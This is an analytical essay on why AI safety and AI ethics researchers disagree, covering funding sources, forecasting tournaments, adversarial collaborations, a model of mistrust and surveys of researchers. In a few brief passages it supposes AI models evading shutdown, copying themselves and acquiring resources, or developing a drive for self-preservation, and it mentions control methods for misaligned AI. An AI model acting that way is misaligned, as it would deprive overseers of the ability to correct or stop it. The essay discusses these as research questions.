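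The two figures measure different things. Humanity AI covers democracy, education, culture, labour and security, and will pay for advocacy and community projects as well as research. Its total includes grants that its members make separately, and it is unclear how much of this money they would have spent anyway. Research counts are also hard to compare. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* finds about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, but that count includes work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* deliberately leaves out.

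In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call that invited communities "to set the agenda", including by challenging AI that does not serve them. But projects had to concern education, work or culture, and those that relied on an AI model would get priority if anyone could download that model. Auditing algorithms for bias, the best-known work in AI ethics, was not one of these areas.

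Some funders now overlap in the work they support. A notice from Arizona State University (2026) advertises $10 million to $30 million from Coefficient for work on how AI will affect people in poorer countries. Weeks after Humanity AI's call, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American community groups, arts organisations and local news outlets, which do not have to use any particular product.

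Technology companies have funded academic work on ethics for much longer. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared this funding with the tobacco industry's support for health research. *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022) cites Abdalla and Abdalla's estimate that 58 per cent of AI ethics faculty at MIT, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley had received money from large technology companies. For AI research in general, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that these companies had funded 10 per cent of papers at the top conferences between 2018 and 2022. The two figures do not show that ethics is unusually dependent on company money, because the first is a share of faculty and the second is a share of papers.

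The third source of funding, the US government, became unreliable in 2025. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began cancelling grants that April, soon after another agency had dropped "AI fairness" from its research vocabulary. The first 380 cancelled grants included one for a computer scientist's work on reducing bias in medical information, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*. Casey Fiesler at the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching people about AI. She was given no explanation, but told Zimmer and Miller (2025) she suspected the word "misinformation" in her abstract was the reason.

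By 21 May 2025 the NSF had ended over 1,700 grants. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) records 800 in science education and nearly 300 in the social sciences, together almost two-thirds of the total. No total exists for AI ethics alone. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the $20 million for the NSF's AI safety programme in 2023 and 2024.

### Investors pay for acceleration

Accelerationists need grants less because investors pay for the work accelerationists most want done. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts over $11 billion invested in OpenAI and over $7 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. Comparing these sums with the grants above would be misleading, because most of the money goes to chips and products, and Anthropic is hardly an accelerationist company. Nobody publishes a total for the narrower work of firms such as Mechanize and Extropic.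 Gage (2026) documents in *The AI factions* that venture capital also finances the movement's politics.

Mechanize does not fit easily with the theory that people believe what their funders believe, because its founders came from Epoch AI, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had supported since 2022. Coefficient later renewed its support for Epoch with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given in the previous four years.

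### Three ways money can influence research

A funder can change a field without changing anybody's mind, by choosing whom to support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 researchers want to study jailbreaks and 50 want to study conceptual questions. If a funder funds 40 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, it makes 20 grants for jailbreaks and 5 for conceptual questions. Four-fifths of the funded work is then on jailbreaks, though no researcher has switched topics.

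There is good evidence that funders select people. Coefficient pays for scholarships, courses and the MATS training programme, which reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Good Ventures declines to fund some groups that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, including certain conservative policy groups. In the comments on the 2026 recruitment post, a manager named four colleagues Coefficient had hired more or less straight from university, and a commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Companies select people through pay. Justen reports that 71 per cent of new AI PhDs go into industry and 20 per cent into academia, whereas the split was roughly equal in 2011. None of this evidence shows what the same people would have studied without the money.

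Researchers may also change their topics to suit the funder, which is a separate mechanism. If 20 of the 50 conceptual researchers in the example switch to jailbreaks to improve their chances, the funder makes 28 grants for jailbreaks and 3 for conceptual work, so about 90 per cent of the grants go to jailbreaks. An outsider who counted the funded projects could not distinguish this from the funder having a slightly stronger preference for certain people.

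Coefficient's stars and daggers show that it tried to steer applicants, but not how many changed their research plans as a result. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors must adapt their work to attract company money, but their figures on financial ties are better evidence of the opportunity for such influence than of its effect. Companies also choose topics for their own staff. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines which safety topics companies are likely to pursue, information that could help governments and philanthropists decide what else needs support.

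Reluctance to criticise a funder is the hardest of the three to observe, because criticism that was never written can't be counted. The clearest case is Google's attempt to stop Gebru's paper, though Google was her employer as well as her funder. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites research that found company influence had created conflicts of interest in peer review at FAccT.

In AI safety, the worry about funders' influence centres on Anthropic. Justen notes that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and joined the company in 2025, that Luke Muehlhauser sat on its board until 2024 while running Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, and that Moskovitz was an early investor. Moskovitz reportedly moved his stake, worth more than $500 million, into a separate non-profit in early 2025. A grantee might well hesitate to criticise Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center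 for AI Safety has said that some groups were afraid to sign a statement against the company in 2026.

Others have not hesitated. Justen works for an organisation that Coefficient funds, and he disclosed this at the top of the article that lists the connections. MIRI, which campaigns for a halt to the kind of work Anthropic does, has also received money from Open Philanthropy. But the pressure may grow. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity and that about half of its employees take part in a scheme that matches their donations. If much of that money goes to AI safety, the field will get a large share of its income from a company it is supposed to watch.

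### How to tell money from belief

The most useful cases are those in which a researcher's funding and beliefs conflict. Gebru lost her Google salary and kept criticising large language models with foundation money, which suggests that belief mattered more. MIRI was still a research institute in 2021, when it received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4 million from Buterin, and it turned to advocacy in 2024. Its pessimism about alignment research, not the gifts, explains the direction of that change. But both Gebru and MIRI found donors who agreed with them. Researchers who found none may have changed subject or left the field, and they are much harder to trace.

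Coefficient could run a better test with its own records by comparing what applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant in the 2025 call were publishing two years later. If those who missed out studied the starred topics anyway, the money mostly sped up work that applicants already believed in. If they went back to other subjects, their choice of topic depended on the funding.

The NSF's cancellations allow a harsher version of the FTX test, because this time the funder turned against the subject itself. Researchers who keep measuring bias on smaller budgets presumably think the work matters, while those who switch to topics the agency still supports probably chose their earlier work for the funding. Titles and abstracts will be a poor guide to who has switched, since a researcher can delete "misinformation" from an application and run the same experiment.

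## 2022 to 2026: forecasters test whether the two sides can agree

If belief shapes a research agenda at least as much as money does, it matters whether argument can change people's beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict the future, has tested this twice by bringing together people who disagreed about the risk of extinction and giving them reasons to listen to one another.

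### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or other dangers. The rest were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions but usually no expertise in the subject. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, designed to encourage both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

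*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent. It adds that the experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but by a smaller margin. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

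Karger and his co-authors think participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because they would never be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. This is weak evidence, since anyone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2045 should forecast the same way. They also observe that the same people overestimated how worried everyone else would be. This is stronger evidence, since one would expect that mistake from people who mostly talk to those who agree with them.

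Most of the superforecasters had played no part in the quarrels between AI safety and its critics, and they were not competing with safety researchers for grants or jobs. Yet they kept disagreeing with the experts, so hostility between communities cannot be the only reason disagreements about AI risk persist.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

Some readers had simpler explanations for the results. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and others complained that the experts knew little about machine learning or that discussion had dwindled. A smaller, more intensive test that FRI ran in April and May 2023 helps to check these explanations. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what evidence would bring their views closer.

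Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament, and nine were superforecasters. The other eleven were safety researchers and well-informed generalists who worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended or approved many of this second group. The participants read, wrote forecasts and argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Each also had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which both had to summarise the other's view. FRI paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week, and some worked longer without pay.

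The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
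| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of even this small change came from persuasion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Nearly as many sceptics lowered their estimates as raised them.

Misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the other side's best arguments, each group gave roughly the list that the other group gave for itself. For example, the concerned participants accurately reported the sceptics' arguments that many things would have to go wrong at once and that killing everybody is hard. The 22 participants understood each other fairly well and still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred. Häggström may still be right to blame misunderstanding for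 most of the conflict between AI safety and AI ethics.

### No single question explains the gap

Participants and staff proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 might change somebody's estimate for 2100. They then forecast the answers to the most promising ones. The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar body would find by the end of 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

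The typical pair on this question were a sceptic with the alias Blake, at 0.2 per cent, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael, at 22.9 per cent. If METR found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5 per cent, Blake would hardly move, and the gap between them would widen from 22.7 points to about 30.3. If METR found nothing, Yael would fall to 19.4 per cent and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Their combined forecast gave the finding a 22 per cent chance, so the gap they should expect is

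0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

or about one point less than before. Rosenberg's team measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at about 5 per cent. Most of even this small gain would come from the concerned participants relaxing if nothing alarming happened.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The table shows the median probability that participants expected to assign to an AI catastrophe in each case.

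| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens / if not | Sceptics, if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% / 17% | 1.00% / 0.02% |

Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the first question would not have changed their estimates at all if worried researchers had become less worried. One of them wrote of the alignment researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me". But the question was a poor test of the sceptics' trust, because someone already at 0.1 per cent can't lower their estimate much.

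The concerned group most wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Either group could therefore spend years researching the questions it found most informative without changing the other's mind. Tests of dangerous abilities were the main exception, because both groups would become less worried if the tests kept finding none.

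The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including AI halving the human population or making life miserable for most people. The medians were as follows.

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
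| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

So a good part of the dispute is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. But a question about the next thousand years is very vague, and some of the two sides' agreement on it may only mean that nobody knows the answer.

A single probability can hide ignorance of that kind. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that is known to have a star on one side and may have one on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Two people who gave the lowest and highest figures would appear to disagree, even though they knew the same things about the die.

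Adversarial collaborations rarely end with one side winning. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects, who most often gained a better understanding of the problem. All 29 had finished their projects, though, and scholars who gave up might report worse experiences.

Another 2026 survey produced a much higher estimate of risk. In March, people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answered the same questions before and after a talk and a discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk afterwards was 70 per cent among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched. The higher estimate does not necessarily mean greater worry, because respondents were estimating the risk if AI development continued unimpeded,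 and the survey counted severe disempowerment as well as extinction. The audience had also chosen to come, so the result is weak evidence of whether sceptics can be persuaded.

### Scoring the forecasts against real AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

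| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. But all four probably reflect the same surprise, that language models generally improved faster than expected. The experts' advantage is therefore closer to the ratio from a single question, between two and four to one.

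The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

The scoring could not record any change in long-term estimates, because participants had stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. The correlations between short-run accuracy and concern about the long run were all close to zero, so a reader cannot use the scores to decide whose estimate of extinction to believe.

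The 2023 collaboration also suggests that faster progress would not have moved the sceptics far. They already put a 90 per cent chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, against 88 per cent for the concerned group. They even gave AI a higher chance than the concerned group did of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 (20 per cent against 10), but such a success would have barely changed their estimate of catastrophe. They doubted that such an AI would have a reason to kill everyone, or could manage it by 2100, and progress on benchmarks is much weaker evidence about an AI's motives than about when it will reach a given level of ability.

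The next large batch of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent.

### How mistrust can keep a disagreement going

Philosophers of science have worked out what happens to a community whose members mainly trust people who already agree with them. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) starts with a medical dispute. Some doctors treat "chronic Lyme disease" with long courses of antibiotics, while most doubt that the infection persists. Both groups want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each discounts the other's evidence.

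In their model, researchers choose between a familiar method that works half the time and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Those who believe in the new method try it and share the results with everyone. Those who doubt it stick to the familiar method, which teaches them nothing new, so they can learn only from other people's results. They judge those results by who reports them:

new P(E) = 1 − *d* · *m* · (1 − P(E))

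Here E is the reported evidence and P(E) is how likely the listener thought it was before hearing the report. The distance between the two people's beliefs is *d*, and *m* sets how quickly mistrust grows with distance. The listener then averages over the possibilities that the report is true and that it is false, which is known as Jeffrey's rule:

new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not E) × (1 − new P(E))

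In a hypothetical AI risk example, H is the claim that advanced AI will tend to resist human control, and E is a test in which a model evades shutdown. The listener gives H a probability of 0.20, and the researcher who reports the test gives it 0.90, so *d* is 0.70. Both think E has a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.3 if it is false. Before the report, the listener's probability for E is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. If the listener becomes certain that E happened, their probability for H rises to 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40. If they become certain that it did not, their probability for H falls to 0.04 / 0.60, or about 0.07.

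| Mistrust *m* | Listener's new P(E) | Listener's new P(H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full trust) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 1/0.7, about 1.43 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2, with reversal | 0.16 | 0.12 |

At *m* = 1/0.7 the listener ignores the report. O'Connor and Weatherall tried two versions of the model for larger *m*. In one, the listener keeps ignoring the source, so the belief would stay at 0.20 at *m* = 2. In the other, the listener is so suspicious of the source that they treat good evidence for H as a reason to doubt H, which produces the 0.12 in the last row.

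Moderate mistrust can grow even when everyone is moving towards the truth. In one of the paper's examples, two researchers hold beliefs of 0.6 and 0.3. The first gets a good result with the new method and rises to 0.88, while the second discounts that result and rises only to 0.45. Both are now closer to the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second will trust the first less next time.

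O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 researchers a thousand times for each combination of settings. Without mistrust, every community reached a consensus, usually the correct one. In the version where researchers ignore sources they distrust, 40 per cent of runs across all settings ended in a correct consensus, 10 per cent in a false one and 50 per cent in permanent division, though these shares depend on which settings are included. More generally, lasting division requires *m* to be above 1, so that some listeners stop learning from the other side entirely. When *m* was exactly 1, the communities always agreed eventually, but took two or three times as long as without mistrust.

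The model assumes that everyone is honest, wants the same thing, sees all the results and agrees on what each result would mean. The assumption of shared aims seems fair for AI. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast, notes that the divisions persist even though people share an interest in AI that benefits humanity and in avoiding catastrophe. The assumption that people agree on what results mean fits much less well. In the 2023 collaboration, ten participants thought that world economic growth of over 15 per cent in a year would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four saw no effect. Full trust would not make such people agree, since they could accept the same growth figure and revise their forecasts in opposite directions.

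Researchers can repeat a medical trial many times, but nobody can run trials of extinction. The new method in the model is also better by design, so the people who doubt it are bound to be wrong. Their error is not evidence that the sceptics are wrong about AI.

The participants' preference for their own authorities fits the model, but it concerns opinions, and the model is about evidence. Researchers could test the model directly by showing people the same safety test result and randomly attributing it to a laboratory known for worrying about AI or to one known for scepticism. If people mistrust sources in the way the model describes, they should discount the result more when the named laboratory's views are further from their own. If sceptics reject an alarming result no matter who reports it, a better explanation is the one Karger's team suspected, that people look for evidence that confirms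 their views.

As a remedy, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence. In the AI example, if *m* is 1/0.7, a source at 0.90 has no influence on a listener at 0.20, but a reviewer at 0.55 who confirms the same result would move the listener to 0.30. Distrust is sometimes wise, however. Tobacco companies once set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results, and people who ignored it were better informed. Similarly, a critic may be wise to discount a company's research on its own AI if the reason is the company's stake in the answer and not merely its opinion.

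### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 two groups published opposing accounts of AI's future. "AI 2027", by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within two years and an arms race between the United States and China follows (Prospect, *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird*, 2025). In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to spread gradually, like electricity or the internet. According to their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, a middle ground between the two is hard to find, and people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another.

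That July, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement. They thought AI might well beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and none of them would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that independent auditors should check the most advanced models. They also wanted governments to watch for companies secretly using AI to rapidly improve their own AI.

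They disagree about what comes afterwards. Kokotajlo and his "AI 2027" co-authors expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research by itself. Their median dates for "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can, were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world, and expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. This disagreement affects what each side wants researchers to do. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely heavily on ways of controlling AI that work even if it is misaligned. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept these methods for weaker systems but expect them to fail against superhuman ones, so they consider solving alignment essential.

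The shared policies are useful to a legislator who does not know which group is right. Nobody can use the shared forecasts to find out, because an event that both groups consider equally likely is not evidence for either when it happens. Opponents can also agree and be wrong, as both sides in the 2022 tournament were when they underestimated AI.

The two groups have said they are working together on measurements that would show early on which future is arriving. If they agree on these measurements before the results come in, either side will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result because of who reported it.

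## 2023 to 2026: what each community accepts as evidence

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" both accept forecasts and benchmark scores as evidence, so the two sides can plan shared measurements. AI safety and AI ethics researchers have less agreement to build on. They often publish in different places, and a result that convinces one community may look like an anecdote or a thought experiment to the other. Sociologists call a community's habits of producing, checking and trusting knowledge its epistemic culture.

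### How AI safety researchers gain standing

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied four activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They open with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make those models safer.

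On the forums, established members decide who has standing. *From paperclips to bombs* describes how LessWrong's moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before readers vote on it. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective and admits only people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. Working on alignment for a living is not enough to get in, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Fellowships are also selective. Applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

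In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed explains that in 2022 the team looked first at the FTX Future Fund to see who did AI safety work, and also at the career site 80,000 Hours. This was a sensible way into an unfamiliar field, but it probably made people with ties to effective altruism more visible than others. The team also chose not to examine other communities in depth, so the study can't show which habits are specific to AI safety. Posting preprints, for instance, is common among machine-learning researchers of every kind.

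Ahmed and her colleagues describe AI safety as one coherent community, but *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, reports that the field is more divided than outsiders might think. Ahmed also criticizes the field. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that policymakers were giving in to its "manufactured urgency", although she told Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest.

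### Why they publish outside journals

A researcher's sense of urgency determines how long they will wait for criticism. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. That is an eighth of the time left for someone who expects AGI in two years, but less than 1 per cent for someone who expects it in forty. Two careful researchers can therefore disagree about peer review simply because they expect AGI at different times.

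The AI professor David Krueger also reported more mundane reasons in 2023. When he asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

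However, skipping review makes it easier to overlook earlier work. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods, a mistake that a reviewer from the older field might catch quickly. Criticism of this insularity has also come from within AI safety's funding network, in the magazine Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

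### AI ethics has insiders too

Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* edited by the social scientists Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Burrell told Hendrix that she had asked around for unpublished papers about power in AI after a conference rejected one of her own. The contributors then reviewed one another's work. Metcalf called this "supportive" peer review and said he was a little proud of it.

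Earlier reviewers had told some of these authors that their papers seemed too negative about the computing community or generalised too much about people. The editors took this as pressure not to criticise the field, and they may be right. But a good reviewer would say the same about a paper that really did generalise too much, and authors who have received that complaint are badly placed to judge whether theirs did. An alignment researcher who turns to LessWrong after a conference rejection finds similar readers, who are informed, quick and already sympathetic.

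Ahmed's team traced how AI safety's conferences, foundations and fellowships decide who has standing. Nobody seems to have done quite the same for AI ethics. The closest study is Widder's *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), which draws on 75 interviews with researchers, developers, artists and activists about what makes an ethical claim about AI legitimate. Widder found that some people doing AI ethics work, which was under attack as an obstacle to progress, had sought authority for it in scholarship, automation and numbers. So AI ethics also has the pull towards measurement that critics see in AI safety. Until someone does the fuller study, readers will know more about how people gain standing in AI safety than in AI ethics, and they could easily mistake that gap in the research for a difference between the communities.

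### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Experts might also reject the case for existential risk because they don't know the arguments well. To test this, Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and received 111 replies. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Most of the people emailed had published at a leading machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

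Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think it would have no goals of its own, people could always switch it off, and others exaggerated the danger. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. But the clusters are fairly loose. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

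Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea behind Bostrom's paperclip example. For "scalable oversight", one of the five topics in "Concrete Problems", the figure was 58 per cent. (The paper's abstract states that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but its results show that 21 per cent knew it fairly well or better.)

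Respondents who knew the terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because of their "varying exposure" to the main considerations.

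The survey doesn't show that learning about instrumental convergence makes people more worried about AI. The correlation between knowing about it and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Differences between safety researchers and everyone else could produce most of that correlation. On a five-point scale, the safety researchers scored about 1.7 points lower on whether the risks are overstated. If they also scored 2 points higher on familiarity, on a scale where scores typically vary by about 1.3, the whole sample would show a correlation of roughly −0.19 even if familiarity made no difference within either group. Both familiarity figures are guesses, but plausible ones. People may also read about AI because they already worry about it.

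Field ran one direct test of whether unfamiliarity with the literature affects opinion. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading a short, randomly assigned passage. Three of the passages were warnings about advanced technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. None produced a clear change of opinion. This is only weak evidence against the unfamiliarity theory, because just 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing the literature.

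The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, so a sceptic could turn the theory around and say that unfamiliarity explains their alarm. Unfamiliarity probably does explain some individual cases, but the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project knew the other side's arguments well and remained sceptical.

### Studies of people

Researchers who agree about a danger may still disagree about how to study it. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked AI safety and ethics researchers about "human research", meaning research that collects data directly from people through interviews, experiments, surveys or fieldwork. They received 93 survey responses and interviewed 17 people, recruited largely through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of the survey respondents, 32 did technical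 work, 26 sociotechnical work (such as psychology and social science), 25 governance work and 10 normative work (mostly philosophy).

Each respondent considered four risks and rated several ways of studying them. For biased decisions in courts and hospitals, for example, one could analyse how AI-assisted decisions affected people, or run the model on standard tests of bias. Bo and her colleagues then estimated how much more useful respondents thought the methods that involve people. Their statistical model implies these gaps, in points on a five-point scale:

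| Risk | Sociotechnical | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (serious, already happening) | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Human extinction (serious, in the future) | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Loss of programming skills (milder, already happening) | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Loss of minority languages (milder, in the future) | +0.03 | −0.29 |

Governance researchers came in between, though the difference between them and the sociotechnical group could be due to chance. The ten normative researchers were too few for most of the statistical comparisons.

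Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers "systematically undervalue" studies of people. The figures show only that technical researchers value these studies less than sociotechnical researchers do, which could equally mean that the sociotechnical group overvalues them. Technical researchers still rated studies of people slightly above the alternatives for three of the four risks. The two groups at this conference did not differ reliably on how serious the risks were, so they disagreed more about methods than about dangers.

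Every group also said it would like to do more human research than it does. Respondents rated how much various obstacles had held them back, from 0 (not at all) to 4. Lack of time came first overall, at 2.6. Some of the others were:

| Obstacle | Technical | Sociotechnical | Governance | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Not knowing how to do it | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
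| Preferring existing data | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Ethics approval | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Doubting its usefulness or robustness | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Unlike sociotechnical researchers, technical researchers didn't know how to run such studies, and they found the paperwork harder. They were no more troubled by doubts about the studies' usefulness. Cost must matter too. One interviewee had fully planned a study but could not find the $300,000 it needed, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

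The interviews give a less tidy picture. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher replied, in effect, that you can learn a lot from ten people if you ask them the right questions. A student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks was quietly working social questions into what looked like an ordinary AI doctorate. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies of people for fear that colleagues would dismiss her work as "'woman' research". None of them was judging evidence in the abstract, and for the students, a supervisor's preferences could decide what evidence they used.

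All six authors do human research, and the people who agreed to interviews probably liked such research more than most. Only seven survey respondents worked in industry, so the sample provides little evidence about the companies, where much of the best-funded safety research takes place.

### Three kinds of evidence about one system

A made-up case shows why the communities can reach different conclusions about the same system. A company sells a hiring assistant built on a large language model, and three groups examine it.

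The first group audits the product by submitting 2,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. The assistant shortlists 30 per cent of the applicants with one kind of name and 24 per cent of those with the other, a gap far too large to be chance. The audit shows that this version treated equally qualified candidates differently, but not why it did so or what the next version will do.

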